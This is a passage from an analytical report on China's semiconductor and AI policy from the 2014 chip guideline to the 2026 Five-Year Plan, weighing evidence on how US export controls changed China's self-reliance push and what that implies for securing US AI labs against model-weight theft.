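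In June 2014 the State Council issued a guideline for the chip industry. Its main aims, according to Tiffert, included making chips at 16 to 14 nanometres (a label for manufacturing generations; smaller is more advanced) and building Chinese firms in design, equipment, materials and packaging. The guideline also created a national investment fund, known as the Big Fund, whose first round raised about $20 billion. Tiffert explains the push largely in economic terms. Earlier state projects had fallen short, and China's trade deficit in chips had widened because demand grew faster than domestic output.

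Fear of American spying may have added urgency. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed documents on American surveillance around the world, including the hacking of Chinese targets. This gave Chinese officials good reason to distrust American hardware. In February 2014 Xi Jinping took charge of a new leading group on cybersecurity, and the chip guideline followed four months later. The disclosures probably strengthened the guideline's supporters, but the government had already adopted the goal in 2006.

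According to Tiffert, Made in China 2025, an industrial plan issued in May 2015, called for China to make 40% of the chips it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025. In April 2015, Intel had disclosed that the US government would not let it supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. American officials believed that China was using such machines for nuclear weapons work. The refusal came too late to have shaped the plan's targets or prompted the Big Fund, which already existed. But it did lead the operators of Tianhe-2 to complete the upgrade with accelerators designed in China. In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest, using Chinese processors from a line that engineers had begun well before the refusal.

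China missed the 2020 target by a wide margin. Tiffert cites an industry estimate that puts the share at 15.9% counting foreign-owned factories in China, and at 5.9% for Chinese firms alone. A published target is therefore poor evidence of what a state will achieve and only moderate evidence of how hard it will try.

Spending is better evidence. Tiffert quotes calculations for 2014 to 2018 by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. State subsidies equalled 40% of revenue at SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, 30% at Tsinghua Unigroup and 22% at Hua Hong. The figure was about 3% at TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Most of that period was before the American restrictions that began in 2018, so China was already making an unusually large effort.

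### The AI plans of 2016 and 2017

AI entered Chinese planning through the internet economy. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) lists Internet+, a State Council plan of July 2015 that treated AI as a way to create new services and applications. In May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued a three-year plan for AI itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English version, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*.

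The commission wanted China to match the international level overall by 2018, with several world-leading companies and an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan. Its projects included smart homes, self-driving cars, drones, security cameras, wearable devices and robots. It named no total budget but pointed to existing state funds, venture capital and bonds. Its reasons were all economic. It identified no foreign rival or foreign security threat, and it encouraged joint research with other countries.

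Two months before that plan appeared, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based lab DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The May 2016 plan shows little sign of such a shock. Its drafters were carrying out the 2015 Internet+ policy and may have nearly finished by the time of the match.

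AlphaGo could have had more influence on the AIDP. The State Council completed that plan on 8 July 2017, several weeks after AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The AIDP set three stages:

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
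| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

These sums are targets for the size of the industry, not for state spending. The target of 1 trillion yuan for the core industry was worth about $150 billion at the time. The State Council gave no budget for reaching that target. It told ministries to use existing funds and draw in private money, with the market in the dominant role.

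The 2016 and 2017 plans had fairly similar near-term targets of around 100 billion yuan by 2018 and 150 billion by 2020, although the first was for a market for AI applications and the second for a core AI industry. The 2017 plan (the AIDP), issued 14 months after the first, differed more in other ways. It extended to 2030, aimed for world leadership and described AI as a field of international competition.

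One plausible influence on the AIDP was American policy. In October 2016 the Obama administration published a report on the future of AI and a strategic plan for federal AI research. The strategic plan called for long-term basic research, human-AI collaboration, work on ethics and safety, shared datasets, technical standards and a larger skilled workforce. The AIDP contains all of these. The State Council also wrote that the major developed countries were stepping up their plans and strategies for AI. If the American documents influenced the AIDP, they did so as public documents that anyone could read.

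Bureaucratic politics may also explain some of the new language about competition. The economic planners had issued the 2016 plan, but the science ministry led the work on the AIDP. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, describe the ministry as waning and observe that the AIDP linked AI to virtually every other notable science programme. A ministry that wants to stay relevant has an incentive to present its field as a matter of national strategy. The language may therefore reflect the ministry's efforts to persuade Chinese leaders more than those leaders' own fears.

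The industry ministry turned the AIDP into concrete targets in December 2017. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of its three-year plan, Chinese speech recognition was to reach 96% accuracy by 2020, and the best medical imaging system was to detect more than 95% of certain common diseases. The ministry also wanted an AI training chip that could perform 128 trillion operations a second. Nvidia, the leading American maker of such chips, had announced one that May that could perform about 120 trillion. The similar figures suggest that the ministry used Nvidia's chip as its benchmark. The ministry again gave economic reasons, mainly modernising manufacturing and giving the economy a new source of growth.

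Chinese companies were working on AI before any of these plans, and Triolo and Goodrich argue that the government was building on private development that was already well under way. They say the most important cause of the investment boom was that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent realised AI could make use of their vast stores of data. When officials named a "National Team" of AI companies in late 2017, they assigned each company work it was already doing. Triolo and Goodrich also thought it very likely that Chinese companies together spent more on AI research than the state did.

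This commercial drive did not depend on American lab security, but it was closely tied to the United States in other ways. Baidu had laboratories in Silicon Valley, Chinese firms recruited from American universities, and the main Chinese AI applications ran on foreign chips. Triolo and Goodrich found that the state was not yet making a serious effort to close the gap in the processors that AI used most. The Big Fund had made only one investment in graphics processors, a questionable one, while more than $40 billion was going into memory chips and contract manufacturing.

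### Rivals, secrecy and openness in the AIDP

The AIDP opens its case for action with international competition. The State Council wrote that leading countries were using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It called China's position in security and competition "more complex". It wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and told civilian institutes, companies and the military to exchange results so that new techniques would reach the armed forces quickly.

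Domestic aims follow and take up far more of the text. The State Council expected AI to revive slowing economic growth and help with an ageing population and environmental limits. It also wanted to use AI for social control, by detecting "group cognition and psychological changes" early enough to preserve stability. Most of the plan's detailed tasks concern factories, farms, hospitals, schools, courts and transport.

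The translators stressed different parts of the plan. In the analysis they published with their translation, Rogier Creemers wrote that Chinese officials were focused squarely on the country's own social problems and that it would be wrong to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination. He compared it to a wish list for Santa, unlike the Moon landing, which had a single clear goal. Elsa Kania emphasized rivalry more, writing that China's leaders saw innovation, particularly in AI, as a core part of international competition. The text supports both readings. A government can want both better hospitals and a stronger army from the same technology, and it has little reason to say which it would fund if it had to choose.

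The State Council's AIDP did not mention secrecy at foreign AI labs. It called for research on how AI affects "secrecy protection", but in the context of China's own national security. It also admitted weaknesses in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, software and skilled people, but attributed none of them to foreigners hiding their work.

Much of the plan assumed that foreign science would stay open. "Open-source and open" was one of its four basic principles. The State Council encouraged Chinese firms to buy and invest in foreign companies and to set up research centres abroad. It invited foreign AI companies to do research in China and wanted to recruit leading foreign scientists, partly through the existing Thousand Talents programme. Creemers and colleagues expected these methods to cause friction, and noted that Chinese investment in Silicon Valley start-ups was already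 fuelling an American debate about tighter screening.

The assumption was reasonable in 2017. In June, a month before the State Council released the AIDP, Google researchers openly published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. China's planners had hardly any closed AI research to complain about, so their silence about secrecy is only weak evidence that it would not have bothered them. A government that cared a great deal about access to foreign models could have written the same plan.

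China's goals may not depend on how secure American labs are, but its plans for reaching them relied partly on open access to foreign papers, code, people and companies. Securing only model weights would leave most of that access unchanged. If American labs also hid their methods and stopped hiring or working with Chinese researchers, China would lose inputs that its planners had counted on.

### From the 14th Five-Year Plan to 2026

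China's five-year plans set priorities for the whole economy. The 14th, which the legislature approved in March 2021, listed semiconductors among seven frontier fields that researchers were to "attack", as Tiffert reports. It called for breakthroughs in chip design software, manufacturing equipment and memory. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo notes that officials drafted the plan before the broad American chip controls of 2022 and before generative AI took off. But the United States had already restricted supplies to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, so the plan is weaker evidence than those up to 2017 that China's drive was independent of American restrictions.

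In August 2025 the State Council issued a set of opinions called AI+, a name that echoed Internet+. It wanted adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it expected a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. These are targets for using AI widely, and China could meet them with models somewhat behind the best American ones.

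That October, the Communist Party's leadership set the terms of the next five-year plan, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve self-sufficiency across whole supply chains, according to IGCC, a research institute of the University of California. The legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the plan includes high-performance AI chips, feasibility studies for very large computing clusters and a clause on exploring general AI. That clause is the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

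Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the 15th plan and six in the 14th. Triolo also found the new plan sharper and more concerned with security. But ChatGPT and the American chip controls arrived in late 2022, between the two plans, so the increase could reflect excitement about a new technology, alarm at losing access to chips, or both. Both plans set the same headline target for total R&D spending, growth of more than 7% a year. Total spending can grow at a constant rate even while a large share of it moves from one field to another, just as total Soviet budgets did not show reactions in particular weapons.

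The more urgent language in the 15th plan, which calls for extraordinary measures (EUCLERA translates the phrase as "unconventional measures"), covers chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Research on AI comes in the next passage, with quantum technology and other frontier sciences, where the planners ask for faster breakthroughs in more ordinary terms. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the extraordinary measures as a way to reduce reliance on foreign science and technology. Chinese leaders thus seem most worried about goods that other countries can stop selling to them. Securing US AI labs would not stop those sales, so it may not affect their main worry.

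The plan's opening survey of the world lists protectionism, "hegemony and power politics" and fierce competition between major countries as problems, but does not mention security at foreign labs. The domestic problems it lists include weak consumer demand, pressure on jobs, an ageing population and local government debt. The omission of lab security means slightly more in 2026 than it did in 2017, because the labs had tightened their security somewhat by then. It still does not mean much, since documents at this level rarely discuss what particular foreign companies do. The plan also kept a section on scientific openness that promises to admit foreign researchers to Chinese programmes and facilities.

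A plan for electronics manufacturing followed in September 2026. Its first priority for the industrial base was breakthroughs across the whole chip supply chain, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Its targets were for the sector's revenue to pass 30 trillion yuan by 2030 and for R&D spending to reach 3.5%, Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports. An industry ministry official told Xinhua that the plan would help build an "independent and controllable industrial base".

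### How independent the drive was

In these Chinese plans, the official's word "independent" (*zizhu*, also translated as "indigenous") means that foreigners cannot cut off a technology. A long record of plans for self-reliance does not by itself prove that China's drive is independent of American behaviour, because a country that wants independence from foreign suppliers is usually thinking about what those suppliers might do. Reagan's missile defence project, the Snowden disclosures and the refusal to license Intel's chips all gave Chinese officials more reason to want self-reliance.

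None of those events created the whole effort, however, and fear was only one of its sources. The plans show three motives, and each would respond differently to hardening:

- Domestic economic goals account for most of the 2016 AI plan, most of the detailed tasks in the AIDP and the AI+ targets. Slow growth and an ageing population would give China reasons to adopt AI even if every American lab were perfectly secure, so this part of the effort should barely react.
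- Imitation runs from the 1986 letter, with its proposal to track foreign technology, to the AIDP's resemblance to the Obama administration's research plan. It can make China react even if it feels no threat. If Washington moved its leading labs into a secret government project, Chinese officials might copy the arrangement because they assumed that the Americans knew what they were doing.
- Fear appears most clearly in the chip plans, in the AIDP's passages on security and in the origins of the 863 Program. It would react most strongly to steps that looked military or threatened to leave China permanently behind.

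The balance between these motives has changed. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers mostly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. Many researchers found the 15th plan more confident. A country that aims to lead has less to copy from its rival, but it may also watch that rival more closely.

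If Lee is right, AlphaGo's influence came from a public display of what AI could do. DeepMind had described the program in a scientific journal before the Seoul match. Similarly, secrecy around American nuclear research encouraged the Soviet bomb programme slightly, but the bombing of Hiroshima encouraged it far more. AlphaGo's case suggests that impressive American models will prompt more Chinese effort than the security around them will, although one memorable event is weak evidence for a general rule.

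China set every goal from the 1956 chip plan to the AIDP before the American labs made their security commitments in 2023, so none of these goals can have been a response to those commitments.

The dates of the early plans cannot show how China would respond to hardening, because US labs had almost no hardening when officials wrote them. Later events show that outside pressure can strengthen an existing ambition. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business news outlet, reports that the push for self-reliance intensified after the United States began in 2018 to restrict China's access to chips, semiconductor equipment and machine tools. Chinese planners had already wanted to make all of these at home for years.

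## What export controls did to the pace of self-reliance

Since 2018 the United States has repeatedly cut Chinese firms off from chips and chipmaking tools. These export controls are the best-measured test of whether outside pressure changes a Chinese effort already under way. They have exact dates and hit some firms and products but not similar ones, so economists can compare the two groups. Researchers studying the Cold War mostly had only short series of yearly budget figures.

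### The shocks, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE because the company had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped most of its operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its management.

In May 2019 the department put Huawei, a much larger company in the same business, on the Entity List, so American suppliers needed licences that officials would usually refuse. A year later Washington extended the restriction to foreign factories that used American tools, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips.

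In October 2022 the Biden administration shifted its export controls from targeting individual Chinese companies to targeting China as a whole. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the administration wanted to deny China high-end chips for AI and supercomputing, to stop it from making such chips by withholding design software and chipmaking tools, and to stop it from making those tools by withholding components. The administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, and allies including Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar ones.

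Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls issued a rule to restrict this (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China with more than 12 million units of processing performance. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold. Sales of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, also need licences. The rule took effect on 19 November, so its impact is still unknown.

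The same rule deleted the export-control category for AI model weights, which was the only export control aimed at the files that lab security protects. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration had announced that May that it would not enforce the wider regulation containing it.

### Spending and market share

Most of the recent figures below on Chinese self-reliance come from CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Sujai Shivakumar and two co-authors acknowledge in the paper that comprehensive data do not exist.

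| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund (the Big Fund) | 139 billion yuan in 2014 | 204 billion yuan in 2019; 344 billion yuan in 2024 |
| Chinese-made share of China's chipmaking equipment market | 10–15% before the allied controls | 25% in 2024; 35% in 2025 |
| Chinese-made share of the chips China uses | 10% in 2010; 16% in 2020 | About 30% in 2025, against the Made in China 2025 target of 70% |

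The size of the Big Fund shows the least sign of a reaction to export controls. In March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban, Bloomberg reported that officials were seeking up to 200 billion yuan for the fund's second round. The round closed in October 2019, after the US restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, with almost exactly that amount.

The third round, in 2024, came after the October 2022 controls and was 69% larger than the second, which had been 47% larger than the first. If the earlier growth rate had continued, the third round would have reached about 300 billion yuan, fairly close to the actual figure. American pressure might explain the remaining 44 billion yuan or so, which is 13% of the round. However, two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and Chinese chipmakers also get money from provinces, state banks and tax breaks.

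The equipment share changed much more. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put China's spending on chipmaking equipment at about $30 billion in 2021 and $50 billion in 2024. Combined with the shares in the table, those totals imply that Chinese toolmakers' home sales rose from between $3 billion and $4.5 billion to about $12 billion. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China also rose, from about $26 billion to $37 billion, so a loss of foreign supply does not explain the higher domestic share.

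The domestically made share of China's chips rose by about six percentage points in the ten years to 2020 and by about 14 in the next five. The earlier figures come from a different industry estimate, which may define the share differently, so the acceleration is less certain than it looks.

In September 2022, the agency overseeing China's state-owned companies issued a secret order on software known as Document 79, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024. It told state companies in finance, energy and other fields to replace their foreign software by 2027 and to report their progress every quarter. The order came a few weeks before the October 2022 export controls, so those controls cannot have caused it. Huawei's earlier loss of access to American software and chips may well have, but fear of spying is at least as likely a motive. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that Chinese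 leaders had ordered government offices that year to remove foreign computers and software.

### Why Chinese buyers switched

The Chinese government began its largest push for domestic chips and chipmaking tools in 2014, and CSIS estimates that about $150 billion in public money has gone into it. Yet Chinese toolmakers still had only a small share of the Chinese market in 2021.

CSIS attributes this to a lack of customers. Chipmakers lose money whenever a tool breaks down or ruins silicon wafers, so they tended to buy foreign tools, which were generally better. Officials pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese, with disappointing results. State money could pay a toolmaker to develop a machine, but the toolmaker also needed factories to run the machine every day, find its faults and pay for the next version.

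Export controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to choose a tool from a supplier that Washington could not cut off, even if a foreign one was better, because the owner of the foreign tool could lose access to spare parts, repairs and follow-up orders. Government orders added to the pressure. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Chinese officials kept discouraging purchases of American AI chips even after Washington eased some restrictions and approved sales of Nvidia's H200.

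If this account is right, China's independent drive made its reaction to the controls larger. Chinese factories could switch to Chinese tools only because years of state money had kept Chinese toolmakers in business. Richardson's equations treat drive and reaction as separate terms, so the size of one has no effect on the other. People who argue that a self-driven rival will hardly react assume that drive makes the reaction smaller.

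This explanation has some weak points. The biggest gains came in etching and in depositing thin films, where Chinese firms now supply 40% of the home market. CSIS thinks these sales were probably for making older types of chip, which the controls mostly didn't restrict. Buyers could have feared future controls, but the tools could also have improved without them, since a toolmaker that received its first large grant in 2014 might have had a competitive product by 2022 anyway. CSIS also mentions that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, but the controls were in force for less than three months of that year, so the fall is weak evidence of their effect.

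Chinese buyers also responded by buying more from other foreign suppliers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by economists at the European Commission's research centre, covers four waves of US measures between 2020 and 2023. It compares monthly exports of controlled products with exports of similar products and with exports to other destinations. US chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, and EU equipment exports to China more than doubled.

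Bonnet and colleagues thought the increase showed China adjusting to possible tighter restrictions. Their data stop in August 2024, just before the largest jump in the Chinese-made share. So China apparently stocked up on foreign tools first, and large-scale replacement came later. They also found that Chinese chip production, if anything, grew over the period, which they thought was probably due to long-planned industrial policy.

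### Lithography and AI chips

Progress has been slowest in lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of commercial EUV machines, has never delivered one to China. SMIC ordered a machine in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew the export licence.

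China's interest in EUV predated that refusal. A state optics institute in Changchun led an EUV research project under one of the megaprojects in the 2006 science plan and completed it in 2017. But the work became much more urgent after the refusal. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in Shenzhen came from a six-year government effort, which would have begun around 2019. According to CSIS, former ASML engineers reportedly built it with parts from older ASML machines. This project seems to be the clearest case of a foreign refusal turning an old ambition into a crash programme.

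The crash programme has yet to produce a usable machine. Its prototype had made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). That October, a Shanghai start-up showed its own EUV light source, which had an output of 15 watts, compared with 250 watts or more for the sources in ASML's production machines. The start-up claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese, but the system was still three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reached a similar overall conclusion.

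China is further along with an older method, immersion lithography using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In July 2026, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun producing machines of this type for limited commercial use. James put the planned output at five a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

China has done better with AI chips, partly because it can make them with older equipment, though at a higher cost. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 units of a processor it describes as comparable to Nvidia's H20, and that at least nine Chinese companies have shipped or sold more than 10,000 AI chips each. It also cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

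Some developers now train models on these chips. In 2025 Huawei described a language model with 718 billion parameters that it had trained on about 6,000 of its own processors. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that Washington had put on the Entity List a year earlier, released an image generator trained entirely on Huawei hardware. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, at the authorities' urging, and had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated failures. Export controls gave these companies a strong reason to try training on Chinese chips, which few would have chosen to do on commercial grounds.

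### What happened to individual firms

National totals cannot show what would have happened without the controls. Studies of individual firms come closer, because they can compare restricted firms with similar firms that the controls did not cover.

The most careful of these studies, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines an older measure. In June 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft list had 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review, and the study used those 18 as a control group. It compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only the removed ones, and followed both until 2013.

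The restricted firms' imports of the controlled goods fell by almost 90% from the United States and by 55% from all countries combined. Their R&D spending rose by 49% relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications rose by 41%. The number of patents that Chinese authorities later granted also rose, so simple copying of foreign inventions is unlikely to explain the increase. The response came mainly from private firms. But the restricted firms also had 3.4% lower sales and 5.7% less capital.

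Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded more narrowly, by filing more patent applications related to those goods. These applications rose by 361%, but the increase was only 0.07 per firm a year, which implies a starting level of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax records that began in 2014. If a firm became a supplier because of the controls, they would have counted it as one from the start, which could exaggerate the effect.

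The main result is also less certain for R&D spending than for patents. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted firm with a closely similar one, the patent increase remained, but the R&D increase was no longer statistically significant. Chinese policy may also explain some of the difference between restricted firms and others. American officials chose which products to restrict mainly for their military relevance, in the same years that China's 2006 plan was steering money into strategic technologies, so firms that used the restricted goods may have been getting more state help anyway.

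Later studies look at firms on the Entity List, and their results conflict. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* studied companies on the mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being added to the Entity List significantly raised patent applications and research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which covers publicly traded manufacturers, found that research intensity rose by 16.6% in the following year. The increase was partly due to government subsidies and was larger in state-owned firms.

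That second figure may partly reflect falling sales, because research intensity usually means research spending divided by sales. A firm that kept its research budget unchanged would show the same increase if its sales dropped by 14%. Larger drops seem to be common. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 firms on the Entity List with unlisted firms in the same industries. Listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but did not noticeably affect solvency.

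A listed firm can shrink without China's industry shrinking if its business moves to another company. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in 2020 so that Honor could go on buying American parts. Huawei's revenue fell as a result, but China did not lose the business. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, could not observe whether listed firms moved business into new companies. Their study also covers only an eighth of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, because there was too little data on the rest.

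*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), by a World Bank team, found the opposite effect on invention. It matched firms added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents, and 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors; the others filed no fewer patents, and by some measures more. The decline was also smaller among firms with the strongest patent records.

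Both groups faced the same ban, so losing American goods cannot fully explain the difference. Cao and colleagues point to lost knowledge, because listed firms reduced their joint work with American inventors. This could partly reconcile the conflicting studies. A firm has a reason to invent a replacement for an input it can no longer buy, but losing a research partner makes it less able to invent. But the studies also differ in their samples, methods and the kinds of patent they count, and the World Bank study does not cover the October 2022 controls.

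Evidence on suppliers is more consistent. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected every Chinese organisation on three US control lists and looked for them in a database of supplier relationships. The restricted firms they found ended more relationships with American suppliers, and began more with Chinese ones, than unrestricted Chinese firms did. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American companies that already supplied the restricted firms earned more.

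The American suppliers did not replace their lost Chinese customers within three years. Their share prices fell by 2.5% relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion. The method counts relationships but doesn't measure the quality of the goods, so a restricted firm with as many suppliers as before may still have worse parts. The results still support CSIS's claim that controls redirect Chinese demand towards Chinese producers.

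### Accelerator or brake

Nvidia has been the most prominent critic of the controls. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called them a failure and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this view. It had earned about $17 billion in China in its previous financial year, 13% of its revenue, and had just lost another product line there to the controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

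CSIS reaches much the same conclusion, arguing that the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. But some of its evidence comes from American toolmakers, who also want to sell more to China. They told CSIS that Chinese customers were designing out American products.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to pursue self-reliance whatever Washington did, so it made sense to make that effort slower and more expensive. Liu and colleagues quote Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, who said in 2024 that Chinese technology was years behind and that the controls were working. CSIS itself accepts that the limits on equipment held back Chinese production of chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, at least for a time.

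Long-run data support the idea that China was already becoming more self-reliant in science before the broad chip controls of 2022. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to research papers that used the same scientific phrases. Papers produced in China accounted for 1% of the links in 2000 and 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China's share passed the American share in 2021.

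Those figures show where papers using an idea came from, not necessarily where the idea began, so Chen and Esposito also traced each phrase to the country that first published it. For ideas more than ten years old, the United States still supplied 41% and China 3%. For newer ideas, China's share had risen from 7% to 46%. Shared phrases are a loose measure of dependence, and a patent can rely on foreign software or machines that do not appear in its text. But the trend began long before 2018, so chip controls cannot have started it.

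The two camps often measure different things. Controls plausibly increased China's effort, especially its willingness to buy and improve its own tools, but for now they reduced what that effort could produce. A factory that switches from a better foreign machine to a worse Chinese one adds to self-reliance immediately but probably makes fewer good chips that month. The accelerator argument depends on the extra customers eventually helping Chinese machines catch up. Even if they do, the brake argument holds if the years before then matter more than facing a stronger competitor afterward, which is a reasonable view for anyone who expects AI to advance quickly.

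The evidence favours the view that export controls sped up China's push for self-reliance. Buyers changed their behaviour after seven years in which subsidies had barely influenced them, and the lithography programme became far more urgent after the Dutch refusal. Washington's actions therefore do affect China's chip effort, though not every part of China's progress was a response to them. The chip fund grew roughly as its history suggested, and the growth of Chinese science did not depend on the controls.

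### What carries over to lab security

When Washington restricted chipmaking tools, Chinese toolmakers could win thousands of new orders, and this demand was the main mechanism behind the reaction to chip controls. Securing US AI labs against the theft of model weights does not send new customers to Chinese AI companies, because it withholds nothing that Chinese companies could otherwise buy.

If theft had been supplying useful weights or methods, a Chinese lab that lost this source would still need to replace it. The lab might spend more on its own research, much as firms did after the 2007 rule. The more useful the theft had been, the larger that response would probably be.

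Fear of future restrictions carries over more easily to lab security. Chinese companies bought domestic tools to make chips that the controls did not cover, and state firms had orders to replace software that most of them could still buy. They were preparing for what Washington might do next. Ordinary hardening of US labs gives them little new to prepare for, but hardening that came with new export restrictions would give them much more.

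The World Bank result suggests that strict staff vetting might slow Chinese work more than it spurs it. Vetting could stop American labs from hiring Chinese researchers or working with Chinese colleagues, and the Chinese firms that lost American research partners filed fewer patents afterwards. But those firms lost open collaboration, which had also benefited American firms. Cao and colleagues found that American firms with Chinese partners also filed fewer patents after Washington sanctioned Chinese firms in their field.

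## What China is trying to achieve

China wanted its own chips and wide use of AI long before American labs began to guard their models. Neither goal requires being first to AGI. A country could make its own processors and put AI agents in every factory while staying a year behind the best American models. People who fear an AI arms race are mostly worried about a race to be first, and a country can strongly pursue self-reliance without trying to win that race.

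*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the belief that makes being first seem so important. On this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, the leader's progress will speed up and even a small lead will keep growing. The leader could then develop weapons that disarm its rivals cheaply. A government that believed this would have reason to accept almost any sacrifice to be first, while one that didn't might still want AGI but care much less about who built it first.

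### A race for reach and low cost

Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University's CSET, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that China appears to be in a different race from the United States. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) says that American companies want the most capable systems, whatever they cost, and hope to build AGI that can improve itself, while Chinese companies want their models to be widely used. It says the Chinese companies give away models that cost less to develop and are good enough for many uses, which takes customers from American firms and weakens the leverage Washington gets from supplying the world's AI. Lohn warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the frontier.

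Lohn relied mainly on China's actions as evidence. Beijing itself blocks American AI services. The US commerce secretary had also just told the Senate that China had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had agreed to sell it since late 2025. Lohn concluded that the Communist Party was promoting Chinese chips even if that meant shortages.

The refusal to buy chips is probably the best evidence that the Chinese government was not racing to AGI at that point. If it had expected AGI soon, and thought that the winner would dominate, it would presumably have bought every chip on offer. But it could also have refused because it expected the contest to last long enough for Chinese chips to catch up. The refusal is therefore better evidence of how urgent the government considered AGI than of its final goal. Chinese companies were in more of a hurry. Lohn notes that they smuggled in billions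 of dollars' worth of chips despite restrictions on both sides.

Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, describes contests in efficiency, adoption and physical uses:

- Chinese labs get more from each chip. One method, quantization, stores a model's weights as less precise numbers and can halve the memory that the model needs.
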